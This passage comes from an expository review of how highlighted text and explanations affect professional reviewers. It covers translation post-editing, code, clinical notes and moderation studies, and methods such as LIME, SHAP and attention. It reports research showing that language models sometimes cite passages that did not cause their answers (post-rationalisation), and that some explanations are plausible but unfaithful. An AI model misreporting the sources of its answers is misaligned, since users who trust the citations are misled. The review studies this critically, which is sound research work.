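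Better translation models may make detection harder still. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that automatic scores for whole sentences tracked quality more closely for weak translation systems than for the strongest one. Translators in that study saw such scores while choosing which of several translations to edit, but the scores don't seem to have swayed them much.

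### The cost of false marks

In an invented example, a translation has 1,000 words, 50 of them wrong. The tool highlights 150 words and catches 60% of the errors.

| | Wrong words | Correct words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Not highlighted | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A highlighted word is four times as likely to be wrong as an average word in the text, but four out of five highlighted words are correct. If the translator spends five seconds on each of these correct words, she loses ten minutes. If she checks only the highlighted words, she leaves 20 errors in the text.

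Most translators would read the whole text anyway, so the highlights help only with errors they would otherwise have missed. If this translator finds 80% of errors without help, she would have found 24 of the 30 highlighted errors herself, and the highlights can add at most six corrections. Spending ten minutes on six corrections is worthwhile in a leaflet about drug doses but probably not in a hotel advertisement.

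### QE4PE: 24 translators, four conditions

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with professional post-editors, who correct machine translations. Its 42 translators worked from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the texts in advance, 24 did the main task and 12 judged the results. The main task covered about 6,800 words of social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

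The 24 translators worked under four conditions, with three people per condition in each language. One group saw no highlights, another saw highlights from XCOMET, and a third saw highlights based on variance over ten dropout runs. The last group saw highlights on whatever had been changed by at least two of the three translators who had edited the text in advance. These highlights represent the best that an automatic tool could produce. The researchers first timed everyone on a practice task, then put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each group.

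No kind of highlight made translators systematically faster. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the translator and the passage, but only 41% without them. All the translators later edited a small set of texts without highlights. Compared with their speed on that set, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The later set had only about 1,100 words, so differences between the texts may explain part of these changes in speed.

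The paper also states that highlights significantly increased the speed of the Italian translators. Unless its table has a sign error, however, highlights seem to have slowed them down. The model predicts editing time, and its coefficients for Italian with highlights are positive.

Highlights led Italian translators to edit more and Dutch translators to edit less. The Italian translators edited 5% of the characters without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch translators edited 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them.

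### Separating detection from prompting

Translators may edit many highlighted words because those words have real problems, or because the highlighting prompts them to change words they would otherwise have left alone. Sarti and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing the highlights with the edits of translators who never saw them, a method they call projection.

Suppose translators change 30 of 100 highlighted words. If translators without highlights change 28 of the same words, the highlights mostly marked problems that people would have fixed anyway. If they change only 10, the highlighting probably prompted most of the edits.

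The table applies this to the study's results. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from the ratios that Sarti and colleagues published.

| Language and source of highlights | Marked text edited, highlights shown | Same text edited, no highlights shown | Unmarked text edited, highlights shown | Same text edited, no highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human edits | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
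| Italian, dropout variance | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, XCOMET | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human edits | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, dropout variance | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

All the highlights predicted translators' edits better than chance. Translators who saw no highlights edited 11% to 18% of the text the highlights would have marked in Italian and 22% to 28% in Dutch, compared with 6% and 16% of text marked at random.

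The Italian translators who could see the highlights edited marked text about twice as often as the three who worked without them, and unmarked text about three times as often. The highlights could have directly prompted only the extra edits to marked text. Perhaps they also made the translators suspicious of the whole translation, or the three who worked without them may simply have been light editors.

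The Dutch translators edited marked text about as often whether or not they saw the highlights, but with highlights they edited unmarked text a third to almost a half less often. This drop is consistent with translators taking the absence of colour as a sign that the text was correct, a mistake that Sarti and colleagues warn about in their comparison of detection methods.

Sarti and colleagues report that the contrast between the languages was consistent across participants, and they suggest that cultural factors may explain it. This seems a lot to infer from such small groups. The two languages had fairly similar editing rates with highlights. Much of the contrast comes from the translators who worked without highlights, and there were only three of them in each language.

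Projection also treats the edits of unaided translators as the standard. If a highlight marks a real error that these translators missed, the method counts it as a false mark. It therefore undervalues highlights that catch errors people overlook, even though catching such errors is the main reason to have highlights.

### Planted errors and remaining errors

The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the translations before computing the highlights so that they could test directly for overlooked errors. For example, they removed a "no" from a finding of no significant differences and replaced one enzyme's name with another's.

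| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Human edits | 65% | 63% |
| Dropout variance | 100% | 60% |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% |

The paper describes this as 16% to 20% more errors corrected. These are percentage points, and the rounded figures in the table give 16 to 19. Six translators worked under each condition, so each condition had 78 chances to correct a planted error. Translators without highlights corrected about 34, and those with highlights corrected 47 to 49.

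Highlights based on dropout variance marked all 78 planted errors, but translators who saw them left about 31 uncorrected. They did no better than translators using XCOMET, which marked far fewer of the errors. Evidently, noticing a highlight does not ensure that a translator corrects the error, especially when most highlighted words are correct.

One planted error, an addition to the text, illustrates the opposite risk. XCOMET did not mark it in either language, and only three of the six translators using XCOMET corrected it, compared with all six who worked without highlights. One error can't establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with an error of omission.

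Overall quality scores after editing differed little between conditions. Twelve other translators also labelled the remaining errors in 148 passages. The table gives the average number of major and minor errors combined per translator.

| Version | Italian errors | Dutch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with highlights from human edits | 44 | 120 |
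| Edited with highlights from dropout variance | 119 | 84 |
| Edited with highlights from XCOMET | 99 | 134 |

The human-derived highlights look excellent in Italian but worse than no highlights in Dutch, while the highlights based on dropout variance show the opposite pattern. Differences between the translators in each group of three could easily produce these reversals, so the counts are a poor basis for choosing one kind of highlight over another.

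Most translators said the highlights neither influenced their edits nor helped them find errors they would have missed. Several called them "more of an eye distraction", and the human-derived highlights fared little better than the automatic ones. However, translators with highlights each corrected about two more planted errors, on average, than those without. They may not have noticed this benefit because a translator can't easily tell which errors she would have missed without help. Each also had to pass over several hundred highlighted words without changing them.

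### Adding suggested corrections

In *Smarter edits?*, Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) had the same eight professionals work under every condition, which avoided the problem of unequal groups. Each professional edited eight English–Dutch translations of news and biomedical texts, two per condition, of about 200 words each.

The first condition had no highlights, and the second had highlights from XCOMET. In the third, a language model rewrote the translation, and the tool highlighted every place where the new version differed. The fourth used the same highlights but also showed the rewritten words when the translator hovered over a highlight, and one click inserted them into the text.

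| | No highlights | XCOMET | Rewrite highlights | Rewrite highlights with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Usefulness (out of 5) | – | 2.69 | 3.38 | 4.12 |
| Accuracy as rated by translators (out of 5) | – | 2.75 | 3.50 | 3.75 |

Neither speed nor overall quality differed significantly between the conditions. With only eight translators, the study could have missed a modest effect, and individuals varied widely. One translator became much faster with the rewrite highlights and suggestions, while another became much slower with the rewrite highlights.

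The gain on planted errors is larger than in QE4PE, but the researchers highlighted by hand any planted errors that the tools missed. XCOMET had marked 11 of the 16 errors and the language model 10. If translators fix 90.6% of marked errors and 62.5% of unmarked ones, they would fix roughly 82% with a tool that marks 11 of 16. The true figure would be lower if they paid less attention to unmarked text.

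These percentages also come from few cases. The eight translators had 32 chances in total in each condition, and the percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 corrections. The paper gives other counts, out of 128, which mostly do not match its own percentages. The slightly lower figure for suggestions may be due to chance, as van Tellingen and colleagues say.

The translators again misjudged what helped them. Five of the eight said the highlights made no difference to their ability to spot errors. Seven said the suggestions helped them find errors, and six thought the suggestions made them faster, although the suggestions saved no time on average. The translators also rated the rewrite highlights as more accurate than XCOMET's, even though XCOMET's matched the edits of unaided translators more closely.

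A suggestion may feel better than a highlight alone because it makes a false mark easier to handle. A coloured word with no explanation makes a translator look for a problem that may not exist. If the tool offers another wording, she can see at once what it would change and decline it if she prefers the original. XCOMET also sometimes marked single characters, which are hard to interpret.

Translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. The study does not report how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so translators could have over-relied on them to some extent despite the better user experience. Several translators wanted to be able to switch the help on and off.

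### Low probability or likely edits in code

Programmers face a similar problem when a model writes their code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether a tool should mark the tokens the model was least likely to write or the ones a programmer is most likely to change.

The words a model gives a low probability are often not the ones a programmer is likely to edit. A model can name a new variable in many ways, so the name it chooses will have a low probability even if it isn't wrong. It can also assign a high probability to a common mistake. In one of the study's tasks, the code converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the likely-edit highlights marked only the extra "0".

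To find the likely edits, the researchers had nine programmers correct the model's code, with six working on each task. The tool then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed, a total of 203 characters across the three tasks. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the probability cut-off for the other highlights at 0.694, which covered 205 characters.

Thirty programmers at a large American technology company then completed the three tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. They had ten minutes per task.

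| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability ones. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hides part of the effect, since about 70% of programmers ran out of time with low-probability highlights or none, compared with 44% with likely-edit highlights.

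As in projection, Vasconcelos and colleagues also compared edits to the same tokens with and without highlights. Programmers changed 65% of likely-edit tokens when they were highlighted and 47% when they were not. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. Colour alone therefore did little to prompt changes, and programmers seem to have largely ignored highlights on code that looked right. One said there were so many low-probability highlights that they became noise.

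The researchers built the likely-edit highlights from edits to the same code that participants would see. A commercial tool would not have this advantage, because it would have to predict edits to new code. The human-derived highlights in QE4PE had a similar advantage but made nobody reliably faster. One possible reason for the different results is that programmers can run their code to check a suspected error, while a translator may have to look up a term or settle a question of style.

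In interviews, programmers generally preferred highlights on tokens to a single score for the whole block of code, and almost all rejected exact percentages. Many liked darker and lighter shading that would show them where to look first. Some wanted to set the cut-off themselves, and many asked what caused the uncertainty.

A tool that learns from people's edits won't mark any mistake that programmers usually miss. Several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. Microsoft's design guidance, *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, uses the likely-edit highlights as an example, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

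A tool also cannot highlight a word or line that the model left out. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass every test, but it still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights submitted this version, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with likely-edit highlights submitted it soonest, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 minutes for those with none.

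## How highlighted text is produced as an explanation

Several methods can compute a highlighted explanation, such as the yellow "calf swelling" in the nurse's note, and two of them can highlight different words in the same text.

In an invented example, a tool is given the note "Man, 58. Crushing pressure in chest for two hours. Denies sweating." and outputs a probability of 0.82 that the man is having a heart attack. The simplest way to find out which words mattered is to delete one phrase at a time and rerun the model.

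| Version of the note | Probability | Contribution of the deleted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.82 | – |
| Without "crushing pressure" | 0.41 | 0.82 − 0.41 = +0.41 |
| Without "denies" | 0.88 | 0.82 − 0.88 = −0.06 |

"Crushing pressure" raises the probability of a heart attack by 0.41. "Denies" lowers it by 0.06, because without that word the note reads as if the man is sweating, a common sign of a heart attack.

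Suppose the tool colours only contributions above +0.10. The doctor sees only "crushing pressure" in yellow, so she can't tell that the absence of sweating lowered the heart attack score rather than having no effect. If the man has started to sweat since the nurse wrote the note, the doctor would want to know that the score partly depends on his not sweating.

Deletion measures only how the score changes when a single phrase is removed, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. If the note also contained "tight chest", deleting either phrase might barely change the score, and the tool would colour neither.

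### Deleting many words at once: LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes words in random combinations. LIME works with any model because it needs only the model's scores.

1. The software makes many versions of the note, often thousands, each with a random set of words missing.
2. The model scores every version.
3. Versions that keep more of the original note get more weight.
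4. The software fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one number for each word present. A limit, K, caps how many words the formula may use.
5. Those numbers determine the colours.

The fourth step looks for the formula with the smallest weighted error:

error = sum over all versions of closeness × (model's score − formula's score)²

The model may be very complicated, so the formula only has to match it for texts close to this note. LIME therefore estimates which few words best predict the model's score for those texts, assuming that the words' effects add up. That assumption is often wrong. For example, "denies" means little unless a symptom follows it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple formula may not be faithful if the model is complicated even close to the note. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and reporting this to the user.

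SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A phrase's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which one could add the phrases to the note:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all phrases, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out phrase i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the phrases in which exactly the phrases in S come before phrase i. The second is the change in the score when phrase i is added to S.

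Suppose the model scores the chest-pain note at 0.57 when "crushing pressure" and "denies" are both missing and the rest of the text is fixed. Adding "crushing pressure" first raises the score from 0.57 to 0.88, a gain of 0.31, and adding it after "denies" raises the score from 0.41 to 0.82, a gain of 0.41. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.36. Adding "denies" lowers the score by 0.16 if it comes first and by 0.06 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.11. The two values add up to 0.25, the difference between the scores with both phrases (0.82) and with neither (0.57). The contributions from simple deletion add up to 0.35, which does not equal that difference.

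SHAP divides the difference between a starting score and the final score among the phrases. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature is assigned zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

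Ten phrases have 1,024 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so practical versions score only a sample of them. They also need a rule for how the model handles a missing phrase. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which is a poor assumption for words in a sentence.

### Gradients and attention weights

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a word, that is, how fast the score would change if the word's numbers changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every word. However, a slight change to the numbers for "denies" doesn't correspond to any edit a nurse could make. Some versions also discard the sign, so "denies" and "crushing pressure" would get the same colour.

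Many networks also compute attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1, and use them to form a weighted average of their internal representations of the words. A highlighter can colour words by these weights with almost no extra computation. A high weight on "pressure" means that its representation counted heavily in the average, but that representation may already contain information from the surrounding words, so the word itself may not have mattered. Because attention weights are never negative, they also can't mark evidence against a prediction.

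### Rationales and cited passages

LIME, SHAP and gradients explain a prediction after the model has made it. With an extracted rationale, the system first selects part of the text, then predicts from that part alone. If it selects only "Crushing pressure in chest for two hours", a sentence about sweating cannot affect the prediction. The highlight shows which text the prediction was based on, but not why the system selected it.

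McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues built a related system for intensive care, described in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*. A language model reads a patient's old notes and writes short snippets of evidence about cancer, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. A second model gives each snippet a separate positive or negative score. The system adds the average score to a starting value based on how common the disease is, which gives the risk on a log-odds scale. A doctor can therefore see exactly how much each snippet contributed.

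The design that makes the system clear also prevents it from representing a finding that matters only in combination with another. The language model writes the snippets in its own words, so it may invent one. Because the system averages the snippets' scores, adding evidence for a disease can lower the estimated risk. For example, if 10% of patients have the disease and the only snippet scores +3, the estimated risk is 69%. Adding a second snippet that scores +1 lowers it to 45%, although a display would colour both snippets as evidence for the disease.

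A language model that answers questions can also cite the passages it retrieved. Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but it doesn't show why the model made the claim. For example, a cited guideline may support a statement about a drug dose even if the model produced the dose from what it learned in training.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

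A faithful explanation can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A designer who hid these highlights because they looked silly would have removed a useful warning that the classifier would fail on other texts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people whether or not the model is right.

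Agreement with experts measures plausibility. For *MedPAIR* (2025), Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues had 36 physician trainees mark the sentences that mattered in exam-style cases, then compared those with the sentences that an attribution method identified as most responsible for three language models' answers. Agreement ranged from 45% to 66%, depending on the model. A fourth model, GPT-4o, reported the relevant sentences itself and agreed with the trainees 48% of the time. These rates can't show whether the models used different information from the trainees or the methods misidentified what the models used.

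Two common tests of faithfulness rerun the model:

- deletion test: score for the whole note − score without the highlighted words
- sufficiency test: score for the whole note − score for the highlighted words alone

A faithful highlight should produce a large difference in the deletion test and a small one in the sufficiency test. Deleting "crushing pressure" produces a difference of 0.41. If the phrase alone scores 0.78, the difference in the sufficiency test is 0.04, so the phrase passes both tests. If the note also contained "tight chest", "crushing pressure" might pass the sufficiency test and fail the deletion test.

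*ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing rationales, scores faithfulness separately from agreement with human readers and describes measuring faithfulness as a problem that needs more research. Both faithfulness tests delete words, which leaves the model with text unlike anything it saw in training, so the score may change because the text is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. The tests also favor explanation methods that themselves work by deleting words.

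### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction, but they found little evidence of either. For classifiers that read hospital discharge summaries for diabetes or anaemia, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations between attention and the effect of deleting words were similar. A simpler network that did not mix information between words reached 0.68 to 0.81.

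A search for alternative weights also found some that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was". Both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. A reader who saw the first set of highlights would think the model had understood the review, while the second set would look like nonsense.

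Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations Jain and Wallace reported but reject their argument from alternative weights. They reply that attention provides one explanation and need not be the only one. They add that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computes them, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

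Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. They then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. Weights that identify important words should improve this classifier's predictions. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
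| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful for diabetes and film reviews, which supports the reply. They were just as useful for anaemia, so the test gives no reason to prefer either set of highlights in that case.

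The weak correlations that both sides accept are probably the more important result for a designer. A doctor who sees coloured words will assume that removing them would change the score, but attention weights are a poor guide to whether it would. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention for this purpose when gradients and similar methods exist. It also notes that the dispute mostly concerned simple networks with a single attention mechanism, unlike the transformers behind current language models.

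Later methods combine attention with gradients. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found that attention weighted by gradients gave the most faithful explanations among the methods it tested. This method was also about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a neutral input and the real one. The tests used models trained on series of hospital measurements, so the ranking may not hold for written notes.

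### Long clinical notes

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a model that used the discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether their hospital stay was longer than the median.

When LIME's ten top-ranked words were deleted one at a time from each of 20 summaries, the model's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions and hardly changed after the third or fourth. A display that coloured all ten would therefore include six or seven words with almost no effect. Many of the top-ranked words were also underscores, numbers or words such as "and", "no" and "Your".

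Miok and colleagues removed such words from one of their charts, leaving medical terms like "blood" and "ureteral". The filtered list looks better, but it may be less faithful, because the model may have relied on formatting. "No" is also a poor word to discard, because it can reverse the meaning of a finding in a medical note.

They also made 500 versions of a short invented note by removing random words, as LIME does. For 86 of them (17.2%), the model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75, although some were close to gibberish. LIME builds its explanation from scores like these, so the colours may partly reflect how the model handles nonsense. The paper doesn't give the score for the intact note, so it is hard to judge how surprising those 86 results are.

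One remedy is to delete only medically relevant terms. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TT-XAI* on 20 summaries for which the model had correctly predicted a long stay. They plotted the model's probability as they removed the top-ranked words, then measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the highlighted words mattered more. The area fell from 0.742 with ordinary LIME to 0.668 when only medical terms were deleted. This gain is modest and based on few cases. The keyword extractor also skipped words of fewer than three letters, so it could not select "no".

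Highlighting also cannot cover text beyond the model's input limit. *TT-XAI* states that the notes often exceeded 6,000 tokens, but its classifier accepted at most 1,024. A doctor might take the unhighlighted text after that point to mean that the model had processed it and found nothing important.

### Citations added after the answer

A language model can write an answer from memory and then look for a passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped cause it.

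In one test, researchers took short phrases from a model's answers and added them to other passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. When the model answered again and repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time. With passages chosen at random, the figure was 12%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and added a control to measure how often a model would cite the passage anyway. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

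For the main model, this happened with 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better overall, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

The gap between 57% and these figures doesn't show that citations have become more faithful, because the studies used different models and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan overstate their result when they call about one citation in seven unfaithful. Their test measures how often a few copied words can attract a citation. A model might use the right passage and still cite another because of the copied words, or it might answer from memory and cite the right passage.

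A doctor who only wants to check a dose can open the cited guideline, and how the model found the dose doesn't matter to her. Faithfulness matters if she assumes that the answer came from the guideline and would therefore change if the guideline changed.

Some researchers use a model's internal signals to identify its sources instead of asking it to cite them. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used attention to link parts of clinical summaries to the source text. When attention was spread thinly, the links were more often wrong and the summary was more likely to contain unsupported statements. A tool could use this signal to warn the doctor that a link is doubtful.

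### What the reader finally sees

All these methods produce a list of numbers, and the designer decides how to turn it into colour. Highlighting single words can colour only "disease" in a term such as "chronic kidney disease". Highlighting whole sentences keeps "denies" together with "sweating", but it hides which word mattered and combines evidence for and against into one colour.

The right unit of text to highlight also depends on the task. *Why do you think that?* (2020) tested a system that had to base each prediction on one sentence. It reached an F1 score of 90 out of 100 on a fact-checking task but only 53 on film reviews, where an earlier system that could select scattered words reached 92. A single sentence may be enough to check a factual claim, but an opinion of a film is usually spread over the whole review. The evidence for many diagnoses is probably spread out too.

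A designer can colour a fixed number of words or every word that scores above a cut-off. Colouring a fixed number, such as ten, highlights unimportant words when only two matter, while a cut-off can leave no words highlighted, as *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) found with a system that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. If the tool always gives the top word in each note the darkest shade, a word that contributes 0.02 in one note will look as important as one that contributes 0.41 in another.

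A second colour in the chest-pain note could separate evidence for a heart attack, such as "crushing pressure", from evidence against it, such as "denies". Ribeiro and colleagues do this in a flu example, with "sneeze" and "headache" in green and "no fatigue" in red. Using two colours this way requires a method that keeps the sign of each contribution, which rules out plain attention weights.

Finally, the designer must decide how to display contributions that are themselves uncertain. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs can give different results for the same note. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this. Miok and colleagues (2026) list instability as a weakness but did not measure it by rerunning LIME on the same note. A designer could run LIME ten times on a note. If the contribution of "crushing pressure" stayed between 0.34 and 0.40 while that of "two hours"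 varied from −0.05 to +0.07, the tool could give "two hours" a pale or striped highlight to show the doubt, or leave it plain. Plain text avoids a false signal, but the doctor can't distinguish an unstable result from a word that the model ignored.

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied a related problem in which the inputs, not the explanation method, were uncertain. Their example model rates wine from measurements such as alcohol content. One display showed the range of each measurement's contribution to the rating. A second display reduced the contributions of uncertain measurements and increased those of the others, so that alcohol's contribution fell from 2.5 to 1.3 and sulphur dioxide's rose from 0.9 to 1.4. In their user study, which did not involve clinicians reading notes, showing the ranges helped people understand the system but slowed them down and did not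 improve their decisions. The second display improved both decisions and trust.

Wang and colleagues suppress uncertain contributions by retraining the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, so that the explanation describes the new model. Alternatively, they change only the explanation, which may then attribute to sulphur dioxide an effect that came from alcohol. They report that suppression made explanations more faithful, but they measured faithfulness over the range of values the uncertain inputs might have had, not for the one value the model received. They also let users switch back to the original contributions, which a clinical tool could do as well.

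## What highlighted passages change in professional reading

If an AI tool highlights "crushing pressure" in a note about chest pain, the doctor can quickly find the main evidence for the tool's prediction. She may use the time saved to check the rest of the note, or she may read only the highlighted words and miss a line about sweating.

There are two opposing accounts of how highlighting affects professional reading. One is that highlights make checking easier, so professionals check more and catch more errors. The other is that highlights narrow reading to the marked text, so professionals miss whatever the tool failed to mark.

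Both effects can occur at once, and the result then depends on how many of the problems the tool marks:

share of problems found = (share marked × detection rate for marked problems) + (share unmarked × detection rate for unmarked problems)

Suppose a reader working alone finds 60% of the problems in a document. With highlights, she finds 80% of the problems the tool marks but only 45% of those it doesn't. If the tool marks 70% of the problems, she finds 69.5% overall, so the highlights help. If it marks 30%, she finds 55.5% and would do better without the highlights. Testing the two accounts therefore requires separate detection rates for marked and unmarked problems, but most of the studies with professionals measure only speed, overall accuracy or opinions.

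### Faster decisions by content moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of explanation on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's policy. They saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation (the text of the rule the post had supposedly broken), and 800 with a structured explanation that tied parts of the post to parts of the policy.

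For example, if a post calls immigrants parasites, a structured explanation marks "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The moderator can then check whether the words marked for each element of the rule meet it.

| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
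| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who preferred it | 2 | 21 |
| Used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored it | 3 | 2 |

Structured explanations saved moderators 7.4% of their average 18.14 seconds per post, or about 18 minutes in a four-hour batch of 800 posts. Generic explanations saved no time, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules.

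All three moderators who slowed down with structured explanations saw them in their first 800 posts. Of the 16 who saw them later, seven sped up and none slowed down. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually handle, so they may have needed time to adjust at the start. The order of the conditions was almost balanced, so this should not distort the average much.

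The experiment does not show that colour alone saves time, because no moderator saw highlights without labels. The structured explanations highlighted words and labelled their role in the policy, while the generic ones did neither and added a paragraph to read.

### Wrong explanations in the moderator study

Calabrese and colleagues used explanations written by people because the best available model scored only about 53 out of 100 at producing them. They made a fifth of the explanations wrong to imitate a model's mistakes. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations.

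That result is weaker than it seems, because half of the wrong explanations could not have led anyone to a wrong decision. For 80 of every 800 posts, the explanation gave a wrong reason but the post did break the policy, so a moderator who followed the explanation blindly would still have given the right answer. The researchers created these explanations by replacing one correct tag with a false one.

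Over-reliance could show up only in decisions on the other 80 posts, which were harmless but came with explanations of a violation. Moderators made about 2,000 of these decisions in each condition, so by a rough calculation the comparison could have missed a drop in accuracy of two or three percentage points. The standard of correctness is also debatable, because Calabrese and colleagues compared the moderators' decisions with crowd workers' labels, whereas platforms usually treat moderators' decisions as the standard.

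The study could not test whether highlights narrow reading. Every explanation pointed to a violation, so no moderator faced a harmful post that the tool had presented as harmless. Moderators could also read a whole post in seconds, and some said they still needed to do so to understand the marked words in context.

### Written reasons or marked words

Moderators preferred highlighted words to a standard paragraph, but clinicians in another study slightly preferred written reasons to highlighted words. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 US clinicians about a model that uses intensive-care admission notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They recruited the clinicians through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and did not require intensive-care experience. Twenty-five were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were physicians.

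Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention weights, three similar past patients, and a written rationale with reasons for and against the prediction. Fifteen preferred the written rationale and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 clinicians complained that these highlights were irrelevant to the outcome. Highlights on words such as "of" and "with" bothered several of them.

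The most popular explanations were rationales written by GPT-4, which had no direct link to the reasoning of the separate model that made the predictions. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome and then generated reasons. LIME, by contrast, measures how the prediction changes when words are removed. Hou and Wang also tried to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant explanations from the survey, although the clinicians still found fault with some of those that remained. The clinicians' ratings show which explanations seem plausible and useful, but they don't show which ones help people make decisions.

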